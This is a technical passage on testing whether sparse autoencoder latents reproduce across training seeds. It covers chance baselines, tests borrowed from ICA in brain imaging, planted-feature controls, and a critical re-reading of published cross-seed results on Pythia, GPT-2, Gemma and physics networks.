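A formal test against the fitted null needs several surrogate datasets. Each one requires training as many SAEs as there are real runs and computing one mean score. If $b$ of the $B$ surrogate means are at least as high as the real one, the $p$-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 surrogate datasets, which with nine runs each means 171 additional SAEs. Few projects have the compute for that. With two or three surrogate datasets, the gap between the real and surrogate means and the jackknife error of each are more informative than a $p$-value.

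In Song and colleagues' experience, two or three runs were enough for a stable mean in a fixed configuration. That may be so, but three runs are too few to estimate well how often training produces an outlier. For each type of SAE on Pythia-160M, they also tried a range of hyperparameters and kept the configuration with the highest agreement. The best of many noisy scores tends to overstate the configuration's true agreement, so a study that selects this way should retrain the winning configuration with fresh seeds and report only the new runs. Alternatively, it can run the same search on the surrogate SAEs.

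### Counting how often one latent reappears

A high shared fraction for the dictionary says little about any particular latent. Gerasimov and colleagues count in how many of $N$ other runs a latent has a match. If those runs are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution with an unknown reappearance rate $p$. A latent without a match in any run has probability $(1-p)^N$ of producing that result, and setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of

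$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/N}.$$

By symmetry, a latent that matches in every run has a rate of at least $1-p_{\max}$.

| Other runs | No match: true rate could be as high as | Match in every run: true rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 8 | 31% | 69% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 95 | 3% | 97% |

A comparison of two seeds therefore can't classify individual latents. With nine seeds, a latent that never recurs could still have a true recurrence rate of nearly one in three. It takes at least 59 other runs without a match to bring that upper limit below 5%, the threshold Gerasimov and colleagues use for unstable latents. They had 95 other runs, but they apply the threshold to the observed share of runs with a match, so they also count latents with four matches as unstable, though the true rate for these could be about 9%.

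Chance matches affect these counts too. Suppose the false-match rate is 5% per run, and chance matches in different runs are independent. Among 16,384 latents without genuine counterparts, an average of nearly a hundred would then match in at least three of eight runs. Requiring at least five matches would reduce that average to less than one.

The independence assumption is risky when the null includes the covariance of the data. A surrogate false-match rate of 5% could come from a different random 5% of latents in each run, or from the same 5% every time because they lie along the leading principal components. In the second case, requiring five matches removes none of the false matches. The two cases can be distinguished by counting how often the same latents reappear across several surrogate SAEs.

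The counts for different latents also depend on one another because they come from the same runs. An error bar for the share of stable latents must therefore come from resampling runs, and it should account for the choice of reference run. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their count with five different reference runs.

### Tests for independent components

Brain-imaging researchers had to make the same decision about ICA, which returns a fixed number of components whether or not the data contain that many. Hyvärinen's (2013) review *Independent component analysis* separates two kinds of reliability. A component is computationally reliable if the algorithm finds it from different starting points, and statistically reliable if it is unlikely to result from chance variation in the data. Restarting the algorithm on the same data tests only computational reliability, as does comparing SAE seeds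 on identical activations.

Hyvärinen therefore compares components from separate datasets, such as recordings of different people. His test code, *ISCTEST*, can also be used on a single dataset if the user splits it in two and runs ICA on each half.

He proposed the first version in 2011. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2011), in *Testing in unsupervised learning (ICA, really), with applications to brain imaging*, describe how it works. The test applies to the columns of the mixing matrix, which play the role of dictionary directions. It assumes that one whitening transformation suits every dataset, after which ICA only has to choose a rotation. Under the null hypothesis, each dataset's rotation is completely random, either because the algorithm failed or because the brains have nothing in common. If $\gamma$ is the absolute cosine between two components in the whitened space, which has $d$ dimensions,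 then

$$t=\frac{\gamma\sqrt{d-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}$$

follows a Student $t$ distribution with $d-1$ degrees of freedom, apart from the sign. This is the law for the cosine of two random directions in another form, so the test amounts to a geometric floor in whitened space.

The test also corrects for the number of comparisons. In recordings of magnetic brain activity from 11 people, with 64 components each, there are $64^2\times55=225,280$ pairs of components from different people. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error probability by this number, so keeping the chance of any false match below 5% requires a cosine of about 0.59. The test found 43 groups of matching components at that error level. For nine SAEs with 16,384 latents each in 768 dimensions, the same calculation with signed cosines gives a threshold of only 0.24, because the higher dimension lowers the threshold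 more than the nearly ten billion pairs raise it.

The version by Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013), in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, tests the components themselves, which in functional MRI are maps of brain activity. Neighbouring points in such maps are correlated, so two unrelated maps resemble each other more than random vectors of that length would. The test estimates this effect from the observed similarities:

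$$\tilde n=\frac{1}{\text{mean of }\gamma^2},\qquad \gamma^2\sim\text{Beta}\Big(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\tilde n-1}{2}\Big).$$

Here $\tilde n$ is an effective dimension. Estimating it needs no simulation, because random rotations leave the sum of the squared similarities unchanged. The mean squared similarity includes the genuine matches, which makes the test conservative. If two people share 20 of 40 components exactly, those 20 pairs alone add $20/1600=0.0125$ to the mean, as much as an effective dimension of 80 would. In a pair of SAEs, matches are a much smaller proportion of all pairs, so this problem nearly disappears.

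Their second correction is to calculate the error rate over components instead of connections. Suppose ten true components from ten people form a group, with 45 connections among them, and the test wrongly adds an eleventh through one connection. The error rate is then 1 in 46 connections but 1 in 11 components, and readers care about the component figure. Error rates for SAEs should similarly refer to latents rather than matched pairs, since one latent that recurs in nine runs produces 36 pairs.

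Hyvärinen and Ramkumar checked the test on artificial data with known shared components. The probability of at least one false group mostly stayed at or below the 10% target, but it rose to 15% when the noise had heavy tails. On real scans of ten people with 48 components each, the stricter grouping rule placed 31% of the components in groups. Lowering the significance level from 5% to 1% reduced this only to 27.5%, whereas extracting 75 components instead of 48 raised it to 49%. They also warn that artefacts can pass, because the test does not distinguish brain activity from a technical disturbance that recurs in every scan.

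*A Simple and Objective Method for Reproducible Resting State Network (RSN) Detection* (Pendse, Borsook and Becerra, 2011) presents RAICAR-N, which estimates the chance baseline by random reassignment rather than with a formula. RAICAR-N groups the most similar components across runs and scores each group by its mean absolute correlation. To simulate the null hypothesis that no component is reproducible, it pools the components of all runs, randomly reassigns them to runs and groups them again, repeating this many times. This preserves the typical shape of the components, including any smoothness that makes them look alike.

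The shuffled runs still contain the genuine matches, however. If two runs both contain a component, the shuffle puts its two copies in different runs about half of the time, and they match perfectly again. If two SAEs share 30% of their latents exactly, about 15% of the latents in the shuffled dictionaries have perfect matches. A perfectly reproduced latent therefore gets a $p$-value of 0.15, which makes RAICAR-N unsuitable for a two-seed study. With nine runs, all nine copies land in different runs only about once in a thousand shuffles, so the problem mostly goes away for latents that appear in every run.

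Pendse and colleagues applied it to brain scans of 23 people. With one ICA run per person, four networks known from the literature were significantly reproducible. The number rose to eight when they ran ICA on 50 random groups of five people. Pooling five people should make the components more reliable, but the groups also overlap. About three-quarters of all possible pairs of groups share at least one person. The 50 groups form 1,225 pairs, but the data come from only 23 people.

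### Applying these tests to overcomplete dictionaries

The random-rotation null needs only a small change to work for SAEs. ICA components are perpendicular in the whitened space, so there can't be more of them than dimensions, and no two can both have a cosine above 0.71 with the same component of another dataset. An SAE dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than dimensions, and it may contain near-duplicates or tight groups that independent random directions don't reproduce.

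To test whether the overlap between trained dictionaries $A$ and $B$ exceeds chance, we can apply a random rotation $R$ to every direction in $B$, match $A$ with $RB$ by the usual rule, and repeat with new rotations. The resulting overlaps form the chance baseline. Each rotation preserves the angles within $B$ and changes only its orientation relative to $A$. With 99 rotations, the smallest possible $p$-value is 0.01. The test requires no additional training, although matching large dictionaries one-to-one 99 times could take days.

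Both dictionaries should be whitened before this comparison, as in Hyvärinen's test. Otherwise the rotation moves $B$ away from the dominant directions of the data, and the null comes out too low. Even in whitened space, the rotation null can only show that the dictionaries are aligned, not whether sparse features or a shared training procedure aligned them. It therefore complements the fitted null but doesn't replace it.

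It is also easy to use separate data by splitting the text by document, so that neighbouring tokens don't end up in both halves, and training one SAE on each half. Grouping needs more care because the ICA tests allow only one component per dataset in each group. That suits perpendicular components, but if one SAE represents a feature with a single latent and another splits it among five, the same rule keeps one of the five and counts the others as unmatched.

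The fitted Beta distribution transfers less well, since an effective dimension is a poor guide to the highest cosines when a few directions dominate.

### Planting features that are known to exist

Every test so far guards against finding agreement where there are no features. A positive control checks for the opposite error, missing agreement where there are features, by planting known features in the data and measuring how much agreement they produce.

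The synthetic experiments of Song and colleagues serve this purpose. Their data consist entirely of sparse combinations of known directions, so an ideal test would always detect structure. In the table, recovery is the mean absolute cosine with the true directions, and agreement is the same score between seeds. The last two columns are calculated from the formula for random directions. One-to-one matching slightly lowers the chance level, so the true corrected scores may be somewhat higher.

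| TopK SAEs | Recovery | Agreement | Approximate chance level for agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 latents, 16 true directions | 0.97 | similar | 0.68 | about 0.9 |
| 160 latents, 80 true directions | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 80 latents, 800 true directions | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.09 |

(The second chance level assumes 20 dimensions, the number used in the related experiments with 800 directions.)

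In the second row, the SAEs found nearly all the true directions, but agreement between runs is far from perfect. If the two runs' errors are unrelated, the best latents for each true direction should agree at about $0.95^2=0.90$. If 80 of the 160 pairs agree at that level, the observed mean implies that the other 80 average only 0.64, which is close to chance. This fits Song and colleagues' explanation that different runs use their surplus latents to copy different true directions.

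The third row gives more reason for caution about treating low agreement as evidence that sparse features are absent. The data consist entirely of sparse features, yet agreement barely exceeds chance. There are ten times as many true directions as latents, so the SAE must leave some directions out or blend several into one latent. Even if every latent matched a true feature exactly, two runs would often learn different features. For example, if each run selected 10,000 features at random from 40,000 genuine ones, only about 25% of their latents would match.

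The features an SAE learns aren't a random selection, though, because learning frequent features reduces the loss more. Song and colleagues divided 800 true directions into ten equal groups and made the second group half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. In an SAE with 80 latents, the number of latents representing each group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.34. By that rule, the most common group gets about 36 latents and the rarest about two, although each group contains 80 directions. In a larger version of the experiment, with 400,000 true directions and 1,000 latents, matched latents that fired more often agreed more closely between runs.

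Their SAEs on Pythia-160M follow the same pattern. Latents that fired 0.1–2.4 times per million tokens had a mean cosine of 0.51 with their matches, compared with 0.96 for those that fired most often. Training used 500 million tokens, so the rarest latents had between 50 and 1,200 training examples, and that alone could explain their low agreement.

Besides frequency, feature geometry is also an obstacle. Gerasimov and colleagues planted features confined to a low-dimensional subspace, and their SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features. A score based on single latents would have missed this planted structure.

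A positive control for a real layer should therefore resemble that layer. One way is to start from the Gaussian surrogate and add planted features with random directions $a_i$ and sparse coefficients $z_i$. To keep the covariance $S$ of the real activations, the Gaussian part gets the covariance

$$S-\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(z_i)\,a_ia_i^\top .$$

This matrix must not have negative eigenvalues, which limits the strength of the features. A single feature has variance at most $1/(a_i^\top S^{-1}a_i)$. If every direction has variance 1, a feature that is active on one token in a thousand can have strength up to about 32. The planted data then differ from the ordinary surrogate only in having sparse structure.

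The next step is to train SAEs on these data with the usual settings and several seeds, and record which planted features recur at each frequency and strength. Suppose strong features that appear on one token in a thousand recur in nearly every run. If the real dictionaries share no latents like these, that is good evidence that the layer has few such features. If features that appear on one token in a million almost never recur, low agreement among latents that rare doesn't show whether the layer has such features, and finding out would require a longer run or more data.

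## What published cross-seed results show against these baselines

None of the best-known cross-seed studies, discussed below, reports a covariance null or a fitted null for agreement, and only one includes a random network. The geometric floor can still be computed for each, because it requires only the number of latents, which every study states, and the dimension of the layer, which follows from the network's architecture.

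| Study and network | Dimensions | Latents | Observed agreement | Geometric floor (mean cosine) | Null reported for agreement | Missing controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 768 | 32,768 | 42% shared | 0.15 | None | Covariance, surrogate data, random network |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 30% shared | 0.07 | None | Covariance, surrogate data, random network |
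| Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M | 768 | 16,384 | Mean cosine 0.82 | 0.15 | None | Covariance, surrogate data, random network |
| Song and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 65,536 | Mean cosine 0.79 | 0.09 | None | Covariance, surrogate data, random network |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 768 | 16,384 | Mean reappearance 75% | 0.14 | Random network | Covariance, surrogate data |
| *PhysSAE*, six physics problems | 128 | 512 | Mean cosine 0.35 | 0.25–0.27 | None | Covariance, surrogate data, random network |

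The floors are this report's own calculations of the mean matched cosine between random dictionaries of the same size. The range in the last row allows for one-to-one matching, which matters more in a small dictionary. Random directions practically never reach a cosine of 0.7 in any of these layers, so the geometric floor does not explain the matches counted in the first, second and fifth rows. Those matches could still come from effects that the missing controls would have measured.

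### Poor matches that lie above the floor

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. The matched cosines fell into two groups, which they call hits and misses. The pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings disagreed were mostly misses and had an average cosine of 0.33.

That is more than twice the floor of 0.15. In the 128-neuron layer discussed earlier, latents without a counterpart matched about as well as random directions, but here they match much better than random directions do. Uneven variance is one possible reason. Random directions would have a median best match of 0.33 if they were spread evenly over about 150 dimensions instead of 768.

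Even in 150 dimensions, random directions would almost never reach 0.7. Such mild, even crowding could therefore explain the misses but not the hits. The hits could still come from a few very dominant directions, or from training converging to the same directions because the covariance determines them.

Paulo and Belrose have released their code and trained SAEs, so anyone can collect Pythia activations, estimate the covariance and compute the covariance null for these dictionaries without training anything. The random-rotation test also requires no training, but the fitted null requires new SAEs.

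### Why the headline figures differ

Gerasimov and colleagues trained their 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, using a billion tokens and 64 active latents. On average, a latent in the reference SAE had a match in about 75% of the other runs. The reference SAE therefore shared, on average, about 75% of its latents with another run, because the order of averaging makes no difference.

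This makes it comparable with the 42% for Pythia, except that the Pythia result used a stricter matching rule and a different network, layer and dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls when the dictionary has more latents or more of them are active at once, and rises with training time. It was also lower in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle. Using the residual stream probably doesn't explain the higher figure for GPT-2, because they found more overlap for GPT-2's feedforward outputs than for its residual stream.

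Song and colleagues report a mean cosine instead of a count of shared latents. They trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using half as many latents and a sixteenth as many tokens as Paulo and Belrose. The smaller dictionary should raise agreement and the shorter training should lower it. Their best TopK configuration scored 0.82, or 0.79 after correcting for the geometric floor. On Gemma-2-2B, the best score was 0.79, or 0.77 after the same correction. Both results are far above what random directions would give, but neither means that about 80% of latents are shared.

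On Pythia, agreement was highest with 20 active latents, the smallest number tested, so even sparser dictionaries might agree more. On Gemma, agreement was highest with 80.

The published results also conflict on which type of SAE is most reproducible. Song and colleagues ranked TopK first on Pythia and the standard ReLU SAE last, at 0.47. But Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU SAEs, and Gerasimov and colleagues classified 76–81% of ReLU latents as stable, compared with 50–62% of TopK latents.

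The geometric floor can't explain this reversal because it doesn't depend on the type of SAE. Dead latents might explain it. Song and colleagues note that their standard SAEs had many, which pulled down the average, and their selected Pythia configuration used the strongest sparsity penalty they tried. Gerasimov and colleagues used an additional loss that trains inactive latents to become useful again. Scoring only the latents that are alive in both runs would show how much of the reversal remains. Rankings of SAE types also may not hold across models, since the agreement of JumpReLU SAEs in the study by Song and colleagues was 0.49 on Pythia but 0.74 on Gemma.

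The effect of width also varies. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries overlap less, which chance can't explain because the geometric floor rises with width. Gerasimov and colleagues found that increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the share of unstable latents from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. The GPT-2 result is what crowding would produce, since each latent has four times as many candidate matches. That result is worth checking against a covariance null, particularly because Salfati found that GPT-2's variance is highly concentrated after the third block.

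### A score close to the floor

The geometric floor changes how the results from physics networks should be read. *PhysSAE* covers six differential equations, with three networks for each equation and three SAEs for each network. The mean matched cosine was 0.353 overall and ranged from 0.33 to 0.37 across the equations. *PhysSAE* interprets this as evidence that different seeds find different but equally valid decompositions.

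Random directions would score between 0.25 and 0.27, so the corrected score is only about 0.12–0.14. Eight of the 512 latents (about 1.5%) had a match above 0.7, which is far beyond chance under the geometric floor. Most of the others are much closer to what random directions would produce.

Even the small excess could come from the covariance. Random directions spread evenly over 60 to 70 dimensions, instead of 128, would have a mean matched cosine of 0.353 too. These networks take only two inputs, position and time, and their hidden states vary smoothly with both, so the activations may well occupy fewer dimensions than that. The study rescales each neuron to unit variance before training the SAE, but this does not remove the correlations between neurons.

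Agreement may also be low here because training stopped too early. Each SAE trained for 600 epochs on 16,000 points in batches of 8,192, which is only about 1,200 updates. Liu found that reconstruction can level off long before the decoder vectors start to agree.

These dictionaries are also barely sparse, with 77–141 latents active at a time, so the uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues adapt can't apply to them. Its spark condition requires every set of $2k$ directions to be linearly independent, where $k$ is the number of active latents, so in 128 dimensions $k$ can be at most 64.

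The networks could have many equally valid decompositions, but the observed score doesn't show that these SAEs found valid ones, because two poorly trained dictionaries would also disagree.

*PhysSAE* includes a permutation test for a different claim, shuffling physical quantities across the grid of positions and times to test whether their correlation with a latent could be accidental. It also argues that ablation has similarly localised effects across separately trained networks (rather than across SAE seeds on one network), even though the latents are not reproducible. The text gives a standard deviation of the localisation score below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table it refers to gives values from 0.11 to 0.33. The table may also include differences between physical quantities, so the two sets of figures might not measure the same variation.

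### Latents that recur and latents that don't

Results from more than two seeds show that some latents are much more reproducible than others. Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one of them. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, independently across runs, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would have had no match in the other eight.

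They also fitted a curve to the share of latents found in only one SAE as the number of runs increased. A power law plus a constant fitted better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many runs were added. But nine runs is a short range to extrapolate from.

Across the 96 GPT-2 runs, about 52% of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% recurred in at most 5%. The other 38% lie in between, though Gerasimov and colleagues describe these as relatively few. This middle group must recur in around 60% of runs on average to give the overall mean of 0.75. Stable and unstable latents are therefore the ends of a broad distribution, with more latents near the ends than in the middle.

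Unstable latents differed from stable ones partly in how often they fired, averaging 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Song and colleagues found the same tendency in Pythia. In the study by Paulo and Belrose, the latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other runs, but many latents without counterparts also fired more often than the average recurring latent.

Stable and unstable latents also respond to different kinds of text. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the latents, then counted words in the high-scoring descriptions. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. In a test with 100 latents, GPT-5 told the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

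A latent that doesn't recur can still have a clear meaning. In one of Paulo and Belrose's examples, a Pythia latent responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model using that description identified the latent's activating texts with 86.5% accuracy. The latent's partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. Their cosine was only 0.10, which is lower than most random directions would reach with their best match. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. Heap and colleagues' results on random transformers are also a reason not to treat a plausible description as proof of a feature.

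Stable latents also account for most of the reconstruction. In the removal experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, the groups of unstable latents were four times as large as the stable groups and fired about 1.6 times as often in total. Yet removing the unstable groups barely changed the explained variance, while removing the stable groups reduced it substantially. Firing frequency therefore can't explain the difference, but activation strength might, since more of the stable latents have high average activations.

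Covariance could still be the cause of this stability. Training an SAE to minimise squared error most strongly favours high-variance directions. If the covariance determines those directions well, they will recur across seeds and also carry most of the reconstruction, as the leading component did in the Gaussian PCA example. Training SAEs on Gaussian surrogates would show whether stable latents carry most of the reconstruction there too.

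### One useful decomposition among many

Paulo and Belrose take the low overlap to mean that an SAE offers one useful way of dividing activation space. They attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the loss and suggest that features can be split into further categories, with no single correct level of detail.

Chance baselines don't weaken this view, because if a fitted null showed that some of the 42% overlap comes from covariance, the runs would share even less evidence of features. Supporting the view requires a positive control with planted features, since runs can disagree even when the data have a correct dictionary. In Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, SAEs with far fewer latents than true directions agreed barely above chance. The interpretable latents without a counterpart could likewise be true features that the other run missed.

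If each run picked its latents at random from a fixed list of features, wider dictionaries would cover more of the list and overlap more. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries overlap less, and argue that SAEs diverge with scale.

But the number of tokens and active latents stayed fixed as the width varied. Each latent in a wider dictionary therefore had fewer training examples on average, and the additional latents may represent rarer features. The lower overlap could come from too little data. Widening the dictionary while increasing the training data in proportion would test this. If overlap still fell, that would be much better evidence against a fixed list of features.

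### Consistency through better training

Song and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They accept that complete agreement is difficult to achieve on real data, but argue that suitable architectures and settings can make dictionaries highly consistent. They add that a useful decomposition is more valuable to science if its parts are stable.

There is good evidence that training choices affect agreement. Song and colleagues saw agreement rise throughout training for all seven types of SAE, and BatchTopK's was still rising when training ended. Ghosh and colleagues found that more data raises agreement, and Jedryszek and Crook raised the shared fraction with a weight penalty.

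Training longer may not be enough to eliminate unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues extended the training of their GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept growing, but ever more slowly. Switching to ReLU SAEs almost eliminated the unstable latents but worsened reconstruction. The ReLU SAE with about 62 active latents explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with 64.

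The dictionary built from recurring latents avoided this trade-off. This shows that a more stable dictionary can reconstruct well, but not that ordinary training can find one from an arbitrary seed.

Of the three interpretations, this one depends most on the fitted null. A setting that raises agreement from 0.5 to 0.8 on real activations might do the same on Gaussian data, for instance by helping both runs reach the optimum that the covariance favours. The setting would then make the method more reproducible without helping it find features. None of the improvements above was reported with this control.

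Song and colleagues also cite the similarity of explanations as support. About 83% of the matched Pythia pairs had a cosine above 0.58, the range where explanations were most similar. For example, both members of one pair responded to the word "births" in Wikipedia category tags.

This shows that cosine is a reasonable measure of whether two latents respond to the same thing, but not why the runs agree. Two latents that point in nearly the same direction will usually fire on similar text, whether the runs agree because of sparse features or because of the covariance. It would be more informative to compare explanations for matched latents with equally high cosines from real and surrogate SAEs, as long as both kinds of SAE are applied to the real activations.

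### A choice of basis within a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable latents are different ways of describing the same region of activation space. For instance, a plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, so two runs could learn different pairs and still cover the same plane.

The region found in GPT-2 is far larger than a plane. The measure of its size is an effective rank based on entropy, which differs from the effective dimension used earlier but also counts roughly how many directions matter. This rank was 59–65% of the layer's 768 dimensions (about 450–500) for unstable latents, and about 80% for equally large groups of stable latents. The unstable latents thus occupy a smaller region, but it still includes most of the space, so any two subspaces of that size would overlap a lot by chance.

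A second test by Gerasimov and colleagues is more convincing. They trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors in one run, then applied it to another. It worked almost as well on the second run, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of around 0.7. Labelling every latent as unstable would score only about 0.18. Unstable latents therefore have something in common across seeds.

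However, the classifier result suggests that unstable latents tend to point in a common direction, which a free choice of basis wouldn't explain. A linear classifier can't recognise vectors merely because they lie in a certain subspace. If the latents pointed equally in all directions within it, every vector on one side of the boundary would have a counterpart on the other. The common direction might be related to the mean activation or to a dominant principal component, and removing those before training the classifier would be a simple check.

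Their synthetic model has a similar gap. It has 32 dimensions, with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly across seeds, while latents assigned to the 20 planar features recurred in only about 25% of runs. If the learned latents lay in the plane, they would match far more often, because a random direction in a plane has a 25% chance of reaching a cosine of 0.7 with any given latent, and ten random latents would include at least one match about 95% of the time. Many of the learned latents must therefore lie partly outside the plane, and something besides the choice of basis must contribute to their instability.

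The mechanism is more geometrically plausible in GPT-2, because a subspace of several hundred dimensions has enough room for two runs to learn thousands of directions without any matches above 0.7. But covariance alone could also produce this pattern, as it does in PCA when several eigenvalues are similar. The random GPT-2 control doesn't settle this, since it tests how often individual latents recur, not whether their subspaces overlap. Settling it would require comparing the subspaces of unstable latents in real SAEs with those in SAEs trained on covariance-matched Gaussian data.

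Gerasimov and colleagues came close to a covariance control in another experiment. If $r$ is the reconstruction error and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations, they replaced the usual squared error with

$$r^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-\alpha}r,$$

where the small constant $\lambda$ keeps very weak directions from dominating. With $\alpha=0$, this is the ordinary loss. With $\alpha=1$, errors along weak and strong directions count about equally in proportion to their variance, much as they would after whitening. Increasing $\alpha$ reduced the share of unstable latents but made reconstruction substantially worse.

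Agreement rose when the loss stopped favouring dominant directions. This could be evidence against covariance as the source of agreement, but crowding could produce the same result. Directions that are evenly spread in whitened space bunch up along the dominant components when converted back to the original coordinates, which raises their cosines. If the matching used the original decoder vectors, as in the paper's other experiments, the improvement may come partly from this crowding. Repeating the matching in whitened coordinates would separate the two explanations.

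### What ablations add

The three interpretations concern directions, but many researchers care more about whether different runs find latents with the same effect on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* addresses this for vision models with its output test. The share of matched pairs that passed ranged from 12% in layer 6 of DINOv2 to 70% in layer 11. When the study matched trained latents at random, no pairs passed.

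The study also derives a condition for two latents to contribute nearly the same vectors to the layer. Let $c$ be the cosine between their decoder vectors, $\rho$ the cosine between their activations over all tokens, and $r$ the ratio of the activations' overall sizes. The squared difference between the contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

A pair counts as equivalent if this difference is at most 0.25. The difference is smallest when the size ratio is $r=c\rho$, where it equals $1-(c\rho)^2$, so $c\rho$ must be at least 0.866. A decoder cosine of 0.7 isn't enough even if the two latents activate on exactly the same tokens in the same proportions, because the difference would still be at least 0.51.

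Although the condition describes the SAE's layer rather than the network's output, it mispredicted the ablation test's outcome for at most 1.3% of matched pairs in any setting of the vision experiments. If language models behave similarly, many pairs that pass the usual threshold of 0.7 would not have interchangeable effects. The share of latents with a functional counterpart may be well below 42% in Pythia, 30% in Llama and 75% in GPT-2.

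High pass rates would be evidence that two runs found latents with similar effects. This would be a better argument for consistent training than decoder cosines alone, and it would also limit how arbitrary a useful decomposition can be. The comparison with Gaussian SAEs made covariance an unlikely explanation for functional agreement in two vision layers, but no equivalent result exists for the language-model SAEs in the table.

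Comparing single pairs of latents is the wrong test of the basis explanation, because one latent's effect could be divided among several latents in another run. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* includes a suitable method, which selects up to eight latents from the second SAE whose combined contribution best approximates that of the first latent, ablates them together and compares the effects. Applying it to the unstable GPT-2 latents would show whether another run can reproduce their effects with a different combination of directions. The control should use the same number of latents from a surrogate SAE, since eight directions can approximate a vector better than one even by chance.
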